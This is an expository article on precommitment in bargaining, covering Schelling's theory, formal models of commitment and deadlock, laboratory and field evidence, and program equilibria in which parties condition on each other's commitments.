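# Precommitment in bargaining between parties that can inspect each other's commitments

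## What a precommitment is and how it changes a bargain

Bargaining is the process by which parties who could all gain from an agreement settle which agreement to make, as in a wage negotiation or the sale of a house. A precommitment, or commitment, is a step a party takes now to remove some of its later options, or make them less attractive, so that it will follow a stated course. Having fewer options can help a party greatly in a bargain, though it does no good in most of life, because once the other side sees that the party can't concede, only the other side can. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic statement of this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Economists and computer scientists have since studied what happens when both sides can bind themselves, and when each can inspect the other's commitments.

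### Dividing 100 units

Two parties, A and B, can share 100 units of something if they agree how to divide it. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get nothing.

The disagreement outcome is what the parties get if they fail to agree, here zero for each. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which neither party can gain without the other losing, here every split of the full 100. A split of 60 and 30 lies inside the frontier, because one party could take the remaining 10 without the other losing anything. A party's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Here it is also zero, because if B demands all 100, A gets nothing whatever it demands.

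Game theorists call this the Nash demand game. In his lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* (2013), Vincent Crawford traces it to *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), in which John Nash extended his theory of bargaining to situations where threats play a role. Nash also supplied the usual test for a stable outcome, the Nash equilibrium. Giocoli defines it in *Nash Equilibrium* (2017) as a collection of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own.

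Every exact split of the 100 passes. Let A demand x and B demand 100 − x, for any x from 0 to 100. If A lowers its demand, the demands still fit and A simply gets less. If A raises it, the total goes over 100 and A gets nothing. The same holds for B. So 50–50 is an equilibrium, and so are 80–20 and 99–1. Demands that leave something over fail the test, because either party could have asked for the remainder. (There is one oddity. If both demand the full 100, both get nothing, and yet neither can improve matters alone.)

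Equilibrium therefore does very little to determine who gets what, though people sometimes settle it by other means. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) put the same problem to an informal sample with $100 at stake, and 36 of 40 people claimed $50. An even split is the obvious choice when the parties look alike. Crawford describes experiments by Alvin Roth and collaborators in which the parties differed. Pairs of subjects bargained over 100 lottery tickets, each giving a one per cent chance of a cash prize, which was $5 for one subject and $20 for the other. When subjects knew only their own prize, nearly all of them split the tickets evenly. When both knew both prizes, the agreements averaged about halfway between an even split and the 80–20 split that would have equalised expected winnings, and they varied much more. Across the experiments, between 8 and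 33 per cent of the bargains ended without agreement, most often where the subjects could appeal to more than one idea of a fair share or did not know what the other knew. These results leave plenty of room for a party that has some way to settle the division in its own favour.

### What counts as a precommitment

Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, defines pre-commitment as "an explicit choice to restrict one's future action space". In Schelling's more mechanical definition, from his 1960 book, a party visibly and irreversibly reduces some of its own payoffs and leaves the rest unchanged. This also covers cases where the party can still choose an option but would get a lower payoff from it.

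Suppose A wants 80 of the 100 units, and signs a contract to forfeit 90 units to a stranger if it ever accepts less. Before signing, A would have taken 50 rather than nothing. Now taking 50 would leave it with −40, so it will refuse. The 90 units are A's revocation cost, which is what it loses by going back on its commitment. If the revocation cost were only 60, A would still accept 61, so a B who understood the contract could offer 61 and keep 39. *Commitment Tactics* (1999), a chapter of a textbook on bargaining theory, treats commitments as partial, meaning that a party can revoke them at a cost. More recently, Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* bases its model of bargaining on the cost of conceding.

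An intention differs from a precommitment because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. A may sincerely resolve to hold out for 80, but when B offers 50, A's choice is still between 50 and nothing. A publicly announced New Year's resolution is harder to classify. The online essay *Precommitments* presents it as an attempt at precommitment, and a commenter complained that the essay keeps drifting from the standard meaning, in which a precommitment restricts later choices. The complaint seems fair, since telling friends about a plan to go to the gym binds a person only to the extent that their scorn would hurt.

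A promise does bind, but it binds a party to the other side, who can enforce it or waive it. The commitments that win bargains have to lie beyond the opponent's power of release. Promises come into their own where each side would be tempted to cheat, and the standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. These are the payoffs in Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), with A's first:

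| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **A defects** | 50, 0 | 20, 20 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and B is in the same position. In the only equilibrium, each party gets 20, which is also its security level, although both would prefer to get 30. Enforceable promises from both would get each of them 30. Schelling suggested that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use, but cannot enforce their promises, may have to destroy the island's usefulness. This achieves what the promises would have achieved, except that neither country can later release the other. He admitted that his definition of a promise breaks down for irrevocable acts like this.

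If A already has an offer of 30 from somebody else and tells B that it will take no less than 30, A has not bound itself to anything. It is giving what Schelling calls a warning, a statement of what one would want to do anyway. For example, a homeowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but he would be making a threat if he said he would shoot. The distinction is less clear when someone binds himself before he speaks, because he would then choose to carry out the threat. The binding act is the precommitment, and the message about it is a warning.

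Threats are closely related to precommitments. A party that makes a threat announces a response it would prefer not to carry out when the time comes, so the threat is credible only if a commitment backs it. Schelling distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes what a party will do, from a threat, which fixes how it will react. The same contract can be either, depending on how the game is set up. If A and B write down their demands at the same moment, a contract that binds A to demand 80 fixes an action. If B makes an offer and A answers, that contract amounts to a threat to refuse 79, which A would otherwise gladly accept.

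Miettinen sets aside reputation, which is not in itself a precommitment. Others may yield to A because A has been stubborn before, even if A has done nothing today to tie its hands. But a party does make a precommitment when it deliberately stakes its reputation. A union that bargains with many plants, for example, can make sure that any retreat at one plant is conspicuous, so that retreating there would weaken its position at the others. The case is less clear when a party's only audience is its opponent. As Schelling describes it, such a party argues that giving way now would make it look soft in the pair's other dealings, and the opponent cannot release it because the opponent cannot convincingly promise not to notice.

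### Schelling's argument

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* imagines two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each of whom knows fully what the other wants. Schelling was willing to assume this full knowledge, and asked what tactics could still achieve. His argument, applied to the 100 units, is as follows.

1. There is a range of agreements that both parties prefer to no agreement, and both know it.
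2. Within that range, each party would give way if it were sure that the other would not.
3. A changes its own payoffs so that it now prefers no agreement to anything less than 80.
4. B learns of this, and understands it, before B has bound itself to anything.
5. B prefers 20 to nothing.
6. So B accepts 20.

The first two premises describe ordinary haggling, in which each party's firmness depends on a guess about the other's. Under the third, A's firmness no longer depends on such a guess. A doesn't have to persuade B of something false about its resolve, because A has made it true. Schelling's example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet of $5,000 with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the seller can either accept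 $16,000 or keep the house.

A's commitment depends on the fifth premise, which may not hold. Schelling noted that the seller might be angry enough to withhold the house out of spite. A party can also misjudge the range and bind itself to a demand that the other cannot meet. But the commitment can work even if A has more to lose than B. If the bargain fails, A forgoes 80 units and B only 20, yet B still has reason to accept, because 20 is better than nothing and B has no reason to care what A would lose. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had held that a plausible threat must hurt its target more than the threatener. Schelling thought this was wrong when the target is certain to respond rationally, though he allowed that it has some force when there is a risk of error, since the threatener may then have to carry out the threat.

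Schelling's best-known example comes from wage negotiations. Union leaders want $2 an hour and expect management to offer $1.60. They first persuade their members that the company could pay $2, and perhaps even that negotiators who come back with much less must be incompetent. The leaders then cannot settle for $1.60 without losing control of the members or losing their jobs, and management faces a strike that the leaders have no power to call off. The example illustrates the tactic but does not prove much about unions. Schelling remarked that an observer can seldom tell whether negotiators use such a tactic by calculation, instinct or accident.

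The game of chicken has the same structure with everything else stripped away. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each would like the other to swerve. In units chosen to match the running example:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| **A drives on** | 90, 10 | 0, 0 |

Without randomising, the game has two equilibria, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other does not. If A is going too fast to stop and B can see this, B must choose between payoffs of 10 and 0. B then has what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash. Without a device like this or a custom about who yields, the drivers may do badly. Myerson works through a similar game in which two people can each claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if they fight over it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each claims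 it 99% of the time and has an expected gain of zero.

Commitment does not help in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, A gains nothing by binding itself to defect, since B would defect anyway. If A binds itself to cooperate whatever B does, B defects and gets 50, while A gets nothing.

### Binding, communicated and in time

The argument works only if A's commitment holds and B learns of it soon enough. The house buyer's bet may not hold. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at that price if he refuses. Once he agrees, the buyer is free to pay more and the haggling resumes. Schelling's remedy was to bet with so many people that gathering them all to cancel would cost too much. The wording of a commitment can also leave a way out. If a union has committed itself to a wage figure,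 the management may offer fringe benefits whose wage equivalent nobody can calculate, which gives the union an excuse to retreat.

A commitment that B does not know about is worse than none. If A has secretly bound itself to 80 and B, expecting an even split, asks for 50, both get nothing. Announcing the commitment is not enough either, because B needs evidence. Schelling observed that a man can show that he has a loaded gun but cannot prove it just by saying so. Secret ballots rely on this need for evidence. Because voters cannot prove how they voted, they cannot sell their votes, and threatening them is pointless.

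Timing is the most delicate of the three. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, where a demand binds its author on signature but reaches the other person only on delivery. If each signs an incompatible demand before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale. A footnote in the 1960 book describes striking railway workers in Japan who sat down on the tracks. Schelling proposed that an engine driver set the throttle to a slow forward speed, climb down in full view, and walk through the station to rejoin the train on the other side. The strikers could then save themselves only by moving. They could defeat him by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they convinced him of it before he left the cab. Doing so after he left would be disastrous, because he would no longer be at the controls to stop the train.

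### What inspection adds

In nearly all these cases, B has to judge A's commitment from the outside, by an audience's mood or a contract's appearance. Schelling conceded that often neither side knows exactly how strong a commitment is. Inspection lets B examine what binds A, including whatever would release A from it. *Precommitments* borrows the philosopher David Gauthier's word "translucent" to describe people who are unaided, because others can read their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. The essay suggests that a mind made of software could in principle come closer to transparency, since any commitment it makes must be somewhere in its programming.

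If B can inspect A's commitment, B no longer has to take it on trust, which makes a sound commitment more powerful and a bluff much less useful. B can also base its own conduct on what it finds. Schelling worked out how much this complicates even a small game, in which each player has two moves and the first player can visibly bind itself to either move or to neither. The second player's plan must then specify a move for each of the three things it might see, so it has eight possible plans. The first player has twelve.

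In that game only one side can bind itself. If B can too, it can make a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what A has committed to, instead of an unconditional one, which fixes B's demand or action whatever A has committed to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives an example from traffic, in which one car wants to cross several busy lanes and another will make room only if the first commits to moving along and not staying in the second car's lane. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A could bind itself to cooperate only if B has made the same commitment, whereas an unconditional commitment to cooperate would have left A with nothing. Each commitment then refers to the other, and such a pair can be written as two computer programs that can read each other's code.

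## When both sides bind themselves to demands

Schelling's house buyer gets his price because the seller has not bound himself to anything. In most bargains, though, both parties could bind themselves by placing a bet, stirring up their members or sending a delegate with strict orders. If A and B each bind themselves to demanding 80 of the 100 units, neither can retreat and both get nothing. Whether rational parties would foresee this and ask for less depends on fine details, such as how likely a commitment is to fail and what a party gives up to make one.

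### Commitments that may not hold

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, first put Schelling's idea into a formal game. Two parties state their demands at the same time. Each then learns privately what it would lose by backing down, and decides whether to back down or stand firm. Sometimes the loss would be so large that the party has no real choice but to stand firm. If both back down, they divide the surplus in a way Crawford takes as given.

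Commitments can fail for ordinary reasons. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, imagine a country that bases its position in climate talks on its emissions per head. If new evidence shows that those emissions are higher than expected, the country's negotiators have an excuse to make concessions, and the commitment no longer holds.

In a simplified version of the game, each party's attempt to bind itself succeeds with probability q, independently of the other's. A party whose attempt succeeds cannot accept less than it demanded. If only one attempt succeeds, the other party takes whatever that demand leaves. If both fail, the parties split the 100 units evenly.

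Now suppose that A and B both try to bind themselves to 50, which gives each of them 50 whatever happens. If A tries for 100 instead, it gains 50 when its own attempt succeeds and B's fails, which has probability q(1 − q), and loses 50 when both attempts succeed, which has probability q². A therefore expects to gain from trying for 100 when q is below 1/2, meaning that commitments fail more often than they hold. Above 1/2, the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, so the even split can be stable.

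Crawford's results follow the same pattern, as Miettinen summarises them. Compatible demands are possible if commitments are likely enough to hold. If revocation costs are fairly unlikely to be prohibitive, both parties make aggressive demands, which clash when both commitments hold. Unreliable commitments therefore encourage aggressive demands but also limit how often those demands clash. In the simplified game with q below one half, both attempts succeed less than a quarter of the time.

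### A small cost of trying

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), Ellingsen and Miettinen showed that the reassuring half of this result no longer holds if each party incurs a small cost when it tries to bind itself.

In the earlier example, where both parties try to commit to 50, A would do better to stay free and save the cost of trying. If B's attempt succeeds, A still gets the remaining 50, and if it fails, the two split evenly. The same holds for any demand of 50 or less, because a free party always gets at least as much. That leaves only demands above 50, and any two of those clash. In a clash, A gets nothing, whatever it demanded. The size of A's demand matters only when A is bound and B is free. A then gets whatever it demanded, so a party that tries to commit should demand all 100.

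Each party now has two options, to stay free or to try for all 100 units. Suppose B tries. If B succeeds, A gets nothing either way. If B fails, A gets 50 by having stayed free, and also gets 50 if it tried and failed, but it gets 100 if it tried and succeeded. Trying therefore adds (1 − q) × q × 50 units, less the cost. At q = 0.9 this is 4.5 units, or 0.045 of the whole. These are the expected payoffs at q = 0.9 before either party pays the cost of trying, with A's first:

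| | B stays free | B tries for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays free** | 50, 50 | 5, 95 |
| **A tries for 100** | 95, 5 | 9.5, 9.5 |

The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma. As long as trying to commit costs less than 4.5 units, each party does better to try, whatever the other does. When both try, both succeed with probability q², or 0.81, and end in deadlock. With probability 0.18 one of them takes everything, and with probability 0.01 they split the units evenly. For this to happen, each party only has to discard options that are plainly worse and expect the other to do the same, without having to guess the other's plan correctly. Miettinen points out that this is a weaker requirement than the usual one for an equilibrium.

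The argument assumes that a free party will agree to receive nothing when the other has bound itself to demanding everything, so Schelling's caveat about spite applies especially strongly. It also assumes that two free parties split evenly, so it is more informative about how often bargains fail than about who gets what.

### When attempts never fail

If q is exactly 1, A gains nothing extra by trying to bind itself when B also tries, and it loses the cost of trying. A's best reply is therefore to stay free and take nothing if B is certain to bind itself, and still to demand everything if B stays free. This is the game of chicken again, and Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes. In two of them one party takes the whole surplus, and the third carries a high probability of conflict.

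In the third outcome, each party tries to bind itself just often enough to leave the other indifferent between trying and staying free. Suppose trying costs 1 unit. If B tries with probability p, A expects 50(1 − p) from staying free and 100(1 − p) − 1 from trying. These are equal at p = 0.98, so both parties bind themselves, and get nothing, about 96 per cent of the time. Perfect commitments therefore allow one party to give way in advance, but the game does not determine which one should.

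The change begins before q reaches 1. With a cost of 1 unit, the gain from trying to commit against a party that also tries falls below the cost once q passes about 0.98, and the parties are then playing chicken. For near-certain deadlock to be the only outcome, commitments must therefore almost never fail and cost almost nothing. Miettinen concedes that such nearly perfect power to commit seems just as unlikely as perfect power.

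### Visible attempts and commitments that expire

So far, both parties have bound themselves without seeing what the other was doing. Li (2011) and Chung and Wood (2019) changed this, and Miettinen reports that the inefficiency disappeared. Suppose q is 0.9, and B sees A's demand before deciding whether to attempt a commitment of its own, but cannot see whether A's attempt has worked. If A demands everything, B has nothing to lose by doing the same. If A demands 94 and leaves B 6, a successful attempt by B would lose it those 6 units whenever A's commitment held, which is just enough to deter B from trying. A can then expect about 90 units and B about 10, so even B does slightly better than the 9.5 it could expect when neither saw the other's move. The problem is that each party would prefer to commit first, without looking.

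Schelling doubted that parties could truly commit never to resume talks, and later models let commitments wear off. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) had commitments decay at random, while uncommitted parties could make new ones. Both parties begin with incompatible offers and wait until one of the commitments decays. They lose time by waiting, and faster decay makes the terms more equal.

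*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models parties who take turns making offers and whose commitments each last a single round. The parties agree immediately. The proposer sees the other party's commitment before making its offer, so it gains nothing by committing itself. The responder knows this, and commits to demanding everything except the minimum that the proposer would accept instead of waiting for the next round. These short commitments give the responder the advantage that the first proposer has in ordinary alternating-offers bargaining.

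### Backing down at a price

A party may also be able to back down from its demand by accepting a known penalty. In Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model, this penalty grows with the size of the concession. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, used the same kind of penalty in a simpler game. The two parties announce demands, and if these are incompatible, each party either sticks to its own or accepts what the other's demand leaves. If both stick to their demands, neither gets anything.

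Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and each loses 10 units for every unit by which it retreats from its demand. If A demands 80 and B demands 20, B can do better by asking for 25. The demands then exceed the total by 5. If A gives way, it gets 75 and loses 50, which leaves it with 25, so it prefers giving way to getting nothing. If B gives way, it gets 20 and loses 50, so it won't. A therefore concedes, and B gets 25. A's large demand made B's commitment stronger than its own, because it left B with a share too small to cover the penalty for retreating.

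This tactic fails against an even split. B would have to raise its demand by more than 5 units before retreating left it worse off than getting nothing, but A refuses to give way once the rise exceeds about 4.5. With these costs, A can get anything from 47.6 to 52.4 units under Dutta's result. If A's revocation cost is 20 units and B's is 10, A gets between 64.5 and 67.7. So a party gains from a higher revocation cost, as Schelling's argument suggests, but loses some of that advantage if it demands too much.

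As both costs rise without limit, the range shrinks to a single division, in which the parties' gains are proportional to their costs. This is a case of the Kalai solution, which picks the point on the Pareto frontier where the parties' gains over the disagreement outcome have a fixed ratio. In the later model, where a clash leads to another round of demands, Dutta again arrives at the Kalai solution, but the ratio also depends on the parties' patience. That result assumes that the parties abandon any plan they would both rather renegotiate. Without this assumption, the parties can make extreme demands and soften them over time, which delays agreement.

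Muthoo's model leads instead to the Nash solution, the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. If both parties value every unit equally and have the same costs, the two solutions agree on 50–50. They differ when a party values each additional unit less than the one before. If A's payoff is the fraction it receives and B's is the square root of its fraction, the Nash solution gives A about 67 units, and the Kalai solution with equal gains gives it about 62.

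Muthoo and Dutta make different assumptions about what happens when the demands clash. In Muthoo's model, the parties settle on the Nash solution to the remaining problem, after deducting the costs of retreat, as if they could renegotiate indefinitely. In Dutta's model, each party can only stick to its demand or concede. It sticks when its cost of retreat exceeds what it would have left, so the costs themselves determine the ratio of the parties' gains.

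### Weak commitments that nobody can check

Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* instead considers commitments that hardly ever hold. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, declared that there was no chance of his government backing down on pensions and labour issues. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts and a freer labour market, in return for 86 billion euros. Most observers had expected him to give way, which raises the question of what purpose his red lines served.

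In Tatur's game, each party can see that the other has tried to commit but not whether the attempt worked. If their demands clash and both attempts failed, the parties are free to compromise. Suppose each attempt holds only 2 per cent of the time and each party demands 51 of the 100 units. A free party can insist on 51 or compromise at 50. With 98 per cent probability, the other party is also free and willing to compromise, so insisting gains one unit. With 2 per cent probability, the other is bound, and insisting loses the 49 units on offer. The expected gain and loss are both 0.98 units, so 51 is the highest demand at which free parties will still compromise. The parties end up at 50 almost every time, and they deadlock only when both attempts hold, which happens once in 2,500 bargains.

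More generally, a free party compares what it would lose in a deadlock with what a slightly better deal would add. If the parties are equally able to commit and meet halfway, their demands settle where this comparison is the same for both, which is also where the product of their gains is largest. So Tatur also reaches the Nash solution as the chance that a commitment succeeds goes to zero. Unlike Muthoo's result, this one depends on the risk of meeting a party that cannot yield. Dutta's parties don't face that risk, because each knows the other's cost exactly.

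The compromise depends on secrecy. If A could inspect B's commitment and find that it had failed, A could insist on its 51 without fear and would have no reason to compromise. Tatur also fairly objects that the models of Crawford and of Ellingsen and Miettinen fix in advance how two parties that are not bound divide the surplus, and so cannot explain the terms of an agreement.

In another group of models, neither party visibly commits. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky 2022) reviews these models, which grew out of one by Abreu and Gul (2000). Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type that always demands the same share and never takes less, and ordinary parties imitate stubborn ones for as long as they benefit from it. Each party waits for the other to concede, and grows surer as it waits that its opponent is stubborn. If stubborn types are very rare and come in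 enough varieties, the division depends only on the parties' patience, so a party that discounts the future twice as fast as its opponent gets a third. In Kambe's (1999) model, the parties first choose their demands, and each then has a small probability of becoming stuck with its own. They choose demands that add up to exactly the whole, and agree at once. Tatur notes that in the limit of Kambe's model, as these probabilities approach zero, a party that is three times as likely as its opponent to become stuck gets no larger share as a result, although in Tatur's own model it does.

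### More than two parties

A bargain between two parties needs the consent of both, but a larger group can choose a rule that doesn't require everyone's consent. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, the outcome depends on which rule the group uses. In each round, every party may try to bind itself to a minimum share, and each attempt succeeds with some fixed probability. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division, and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, the commitments lapse and a new round begins.

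Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which all parties demand so much that they can reach a deal only if at most one commitment holds. If each attempt to commit holds half the time, three parties have a 50% chance of a deal in any given round, while ten parties have about a 1% chance. When commitments are unreliable enough, delay occurs in every equilibrium in which parties behave the same way from round to round. The more parties there are, the more reliable commitments have to be for prompt agreement to be possible.

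If the rule requires all votes but one, the delay disappears. The proposer can leave out the party that demands the most, so each party has a reason to demand slightly less than the others. This result is relevant to bodies such as the European Union, which still needs unanimity for some decisions, though the model assumes for simplicity that commitments last one round, and a government may find it harder to drop a public position. The rule doesn't help when there are only two parties, since neither can go ahead without the other.

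### What people do in experiments

Experimenters have tested these ideas little, considering how old the theory is. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena work in pairs to divide 12 euros into whole-euro shares. One student, the proposer, suggested a division. The other, the responder, set a minimum and turned down anything below it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the pair gained 10 euros by agreeing. Everybody played 16 rounds, with a new partner each time.

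A third of the students played the standard ultimatum game, in which the proposer does not know the responder's minimum. If both players care only about money, the responder should accept anything and the proposer should take all 12 euros. For another third, the responder announced a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. This gives the responder the advantage, and by Miettinen and Perea's reasoning the responder should demand 10 and leave the proposer with 2. In the remaining sessions, both players committed themselves simultaneously and saw each other's commitments before the proposer made an offer. The responder should again demand 10, but the proposer should not commit at all, since it is safer to wait and offer exactly what the responder has demanded.

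No responder demanded 10 euros. The estimated average commitment was 6.4 euros, which is slightly high because the estimate treats a commitment to 6 as lying anywhere from 6 up to 7. The most common choice was an even split. Seven proposers in the experiment did claim 10 euros or more for themselves, on 39 occasions in total. When both players could commit, proposers also committed, contrary to the prediction. By the last rounds, nearly all commitments on both sides were to 5 or 6 euros.

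Being able to commit still helped the responders. By the last round they earned an estimated 3.6 euros in the ultimatum game and about 6 in either game with commitment. Proposers earned about 6 euros in all three games, so the responders' gain came from bargains that would otherwise have failed, not at the proposers' expense. Compared with the ultimatum game, agreement in the last round was 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could. Players wasted almost no money in the late rounds of either commitment game.

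This result is weaker evidence against a theory of deadlock than it appears, because the experiment did not test the conditions that produce deadlock in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. Commitments in Jena were free and certain to hold. Under those conditions, demands that fit exactly are an equilibrium, and only the further argument about the safety of waiting rules them out. Once nearly every responder commits to 5 or 6, a proposer who commits to 6 runs hardly any risk. Miettinen also mentions a doctoral dissertation by Giwa (2010) whose experimental results support the prediction of conflict.

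The results of the sessions in which only the responder could commit are harder to explain if players are selfish. A dislike of unequal payoffs does not fully explain them either, because proposers in the ultimatum game had much the same incentives and were greedier. Chlaß and Miettinen favour two other explanations. People may repay an opponent who has left them good options, and they may care about having as much freedom of choice as the other side. A responder who demands 6 when 10 was possible leaves the proposer better options and more freedom of choice.

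Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which each responder set a minimum offer and a cost of backing down, and the proposer saw both. If the cost was lower than the minimum, the commitment was only partial, like that of the party in the opening example who demanded 80 but would still take 61. Proposers conceded more to fully credible commitments, yet many responders chose partial ones. Responders also largely ignored whether the proposer had committed, even when they were told. In Jena, by contrast, responders demanded about a third of a euro less when proposers could commit as well.

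Laboratory evidence on fairness shows only that people can avoid a clash when they agree on what is fair. In Jena, the main candidates for a fair division were close together, at 6–6 for an equal division of the money and 7–5 for an equal division of the gains. In Roth's lottery experiments, where the players' prizes differed, the fair divisions were much further apart and more bargains failed. Miettinen suggests that a fairness norm can itself supply commitment power, since someone who believes a demand is just may find it painful to back down. If each side picks the norm that favours it, fairness norms then lead to the incompatible demands described in the theory.

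It is also uncertain how far students' restraint carries over to negotiators who act for somebody else. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let one side in an ultimatum game send a delegate whose pay gave them a reason to reject any offer below an even split. The side with the delegate earned more, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, delegation made the division more equal even when the opponent could not see the delegate's contract.

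Evidence from real disputes is mixed. Kiefer (1988) found that an American strike's chance of ending in a given week stays about the same however long it has lasted. That pattern fits commitments that fail at random, but not the usual models of private information, in which settlement becomes more likely over time. Fenn and Rickman (1999), however, found that settlement did become more likely over time in British health insurance claims.

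## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

When two parties each make a conditional commitment, the two commitments refer to each other, and together they may not settle anything.

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. If each commits to going if and only if the other goes, they could both go or both stay at home. If one of them instead commits to going if and only if the other stays at home, no outcome fits both commitments. Bastianello and Ismail stipulate that all the players get the worst payoff in the game unless one outcome fits the commitments and is at least as good for everyone as any other that fits.

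No decree is needed if a commitment depends on the text of the other commitment rather than on the action it leads to. Both texts are complete before anyone acts, so comparing them cannot be circular. Program games use this idea. Each party submits a program that reads the other's program and then acts on that party's behalf. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) sets out a version in which the parties submit their programs simultaneously and every permitted program must finish running against every other. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither party would gain by submitting a different one.

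The programs can be legal documents as well as software. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) mentions companies that can read each other's bylaws, and DiGiovanni and colleagues mention climate bills that bind a country only if other countries' bills contain certain terms. The theory assumes that the program a party inspects is the one that will run.

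### Cooperating with an exact copy

Preston McAfee described the simplest such program in 1984, and Moshe Tennenholtz used the same device when he introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. The program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, each party gets 30 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 50 and the other gets 0. Two copies of the program are an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

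1. If A and B both submit the program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each party gets 30.
2. If B submits anything else, A's program finds a difference and defects.
3. B's new program can then cooperate, which gives B nothing, or defect, which gives B 20.
4. B therefore loses at least 10 by switching, and so would A.

Neither program has to predict what the other will do. In the ordinary game, B can defect while A's cooperation stays fixed. In the program game, B can change its action only by changing its program, and A's program reacts to that change. Mutual defection also remains possible. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any equilibrium of the ordinary game in which the players don't randomise survives in the program game, because each party can submit a program that ignores its input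 and plays its equilibrium action.

### What conditional commitments can enforce

The same construction works far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz proved a general theorem for programs, and Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved one for commitment devices more broadly in 2010. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games. According to the theorem, two parties can sustain an outcome as a program equilibrium if and only if each gets at least its security level.

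Such an outcome is stable if each party submits a program with two branches. If the other program matches the agreed text, the program plays its author's part in the agreed outcome. Otherwise, it plays a strategy that holds the other party to its security level. Such a strategy always exists in a two-party game if the programs can randomise. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the most one party can guarantee itself is also the least to which the other can hold it. A party that submits a different program therefore gets at most its security level, which is no more than the agreed outcome gives it.

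Conversely, if an outcome gave B less than its security level, B could do better by submitting a program that ignores A's and plays B's safest strategy.

Bastianello and Ismail prove the corresponding theorem for commitments that depend on actions, using the same two steps. With four or more parties, however, their decree allows any combination of actions to be an equilibrium, even one that leaves a party below its security level, because no single party can change its commitment and still produce an outcome that fits the others' commitments. They therefore use a stricter test, in which groups of parties may switch together.

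In the 100-unit bargain both security levels are zero, so the theorem allows every division. For an even split, both parties submit a program that demands 50 if the other program's text is identical to its own and 100 if it is not. For a 90–10 split, both submit a program that demands 90 if it acts for A and 10 if it acts for B, but 100 if the texts differ. If B submits a different program, A's program demands 100 and B gets nothing, whatever it demands.

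Every exact split was already an equilibrium without programs. Programs add the wasteful divisions, such as 60 and 30, because a party can now claim the remaining 10 only by changing its program, and it then loses everything. Conditional commitment can enforce almost any bargain, and for that reason it does not choose one. If the parties are considering the two texts above, they face these payoffs, with A's first:

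| | B submits the 50–50 text | B submits the 90–10 text |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits the 50–50 text** | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **A submits the 90–10 text** | 0, 0 | 90, 10 |

Each party wants to match the other, but they disagree about which text to use. Incompatible demands have become incompatible programs.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show how conditional commitments can fail even when both sides reason sensibly. In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on one of three slots for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, both principals get nothing. Each principal may think that the other will probably submit a program that names the other's favourite slot unless it faces an unconditional commitment to a different slot, which it accepts.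 The best reply to that program is an unconditional commitment to one's own favourite. If both principals reason this way, they both commit unconditionally and get nothing, although either could have submitted a more flexible program. DiGiovanni and colleagues also design programs that renegotiate after such a clash.

### Why exact matching is brittle

Two parties who use the copy-matching program must write it identically, down to the last character. If A's version has an extra space, or B's uses a different variable name, both programs defect even though they implement the same policy. Critch and colleagues cite an earlier objection that the test is too fragile for practical use. In a bargain, the text also includes the division, so the parties must agree on who gets what before they can submit matching texts.

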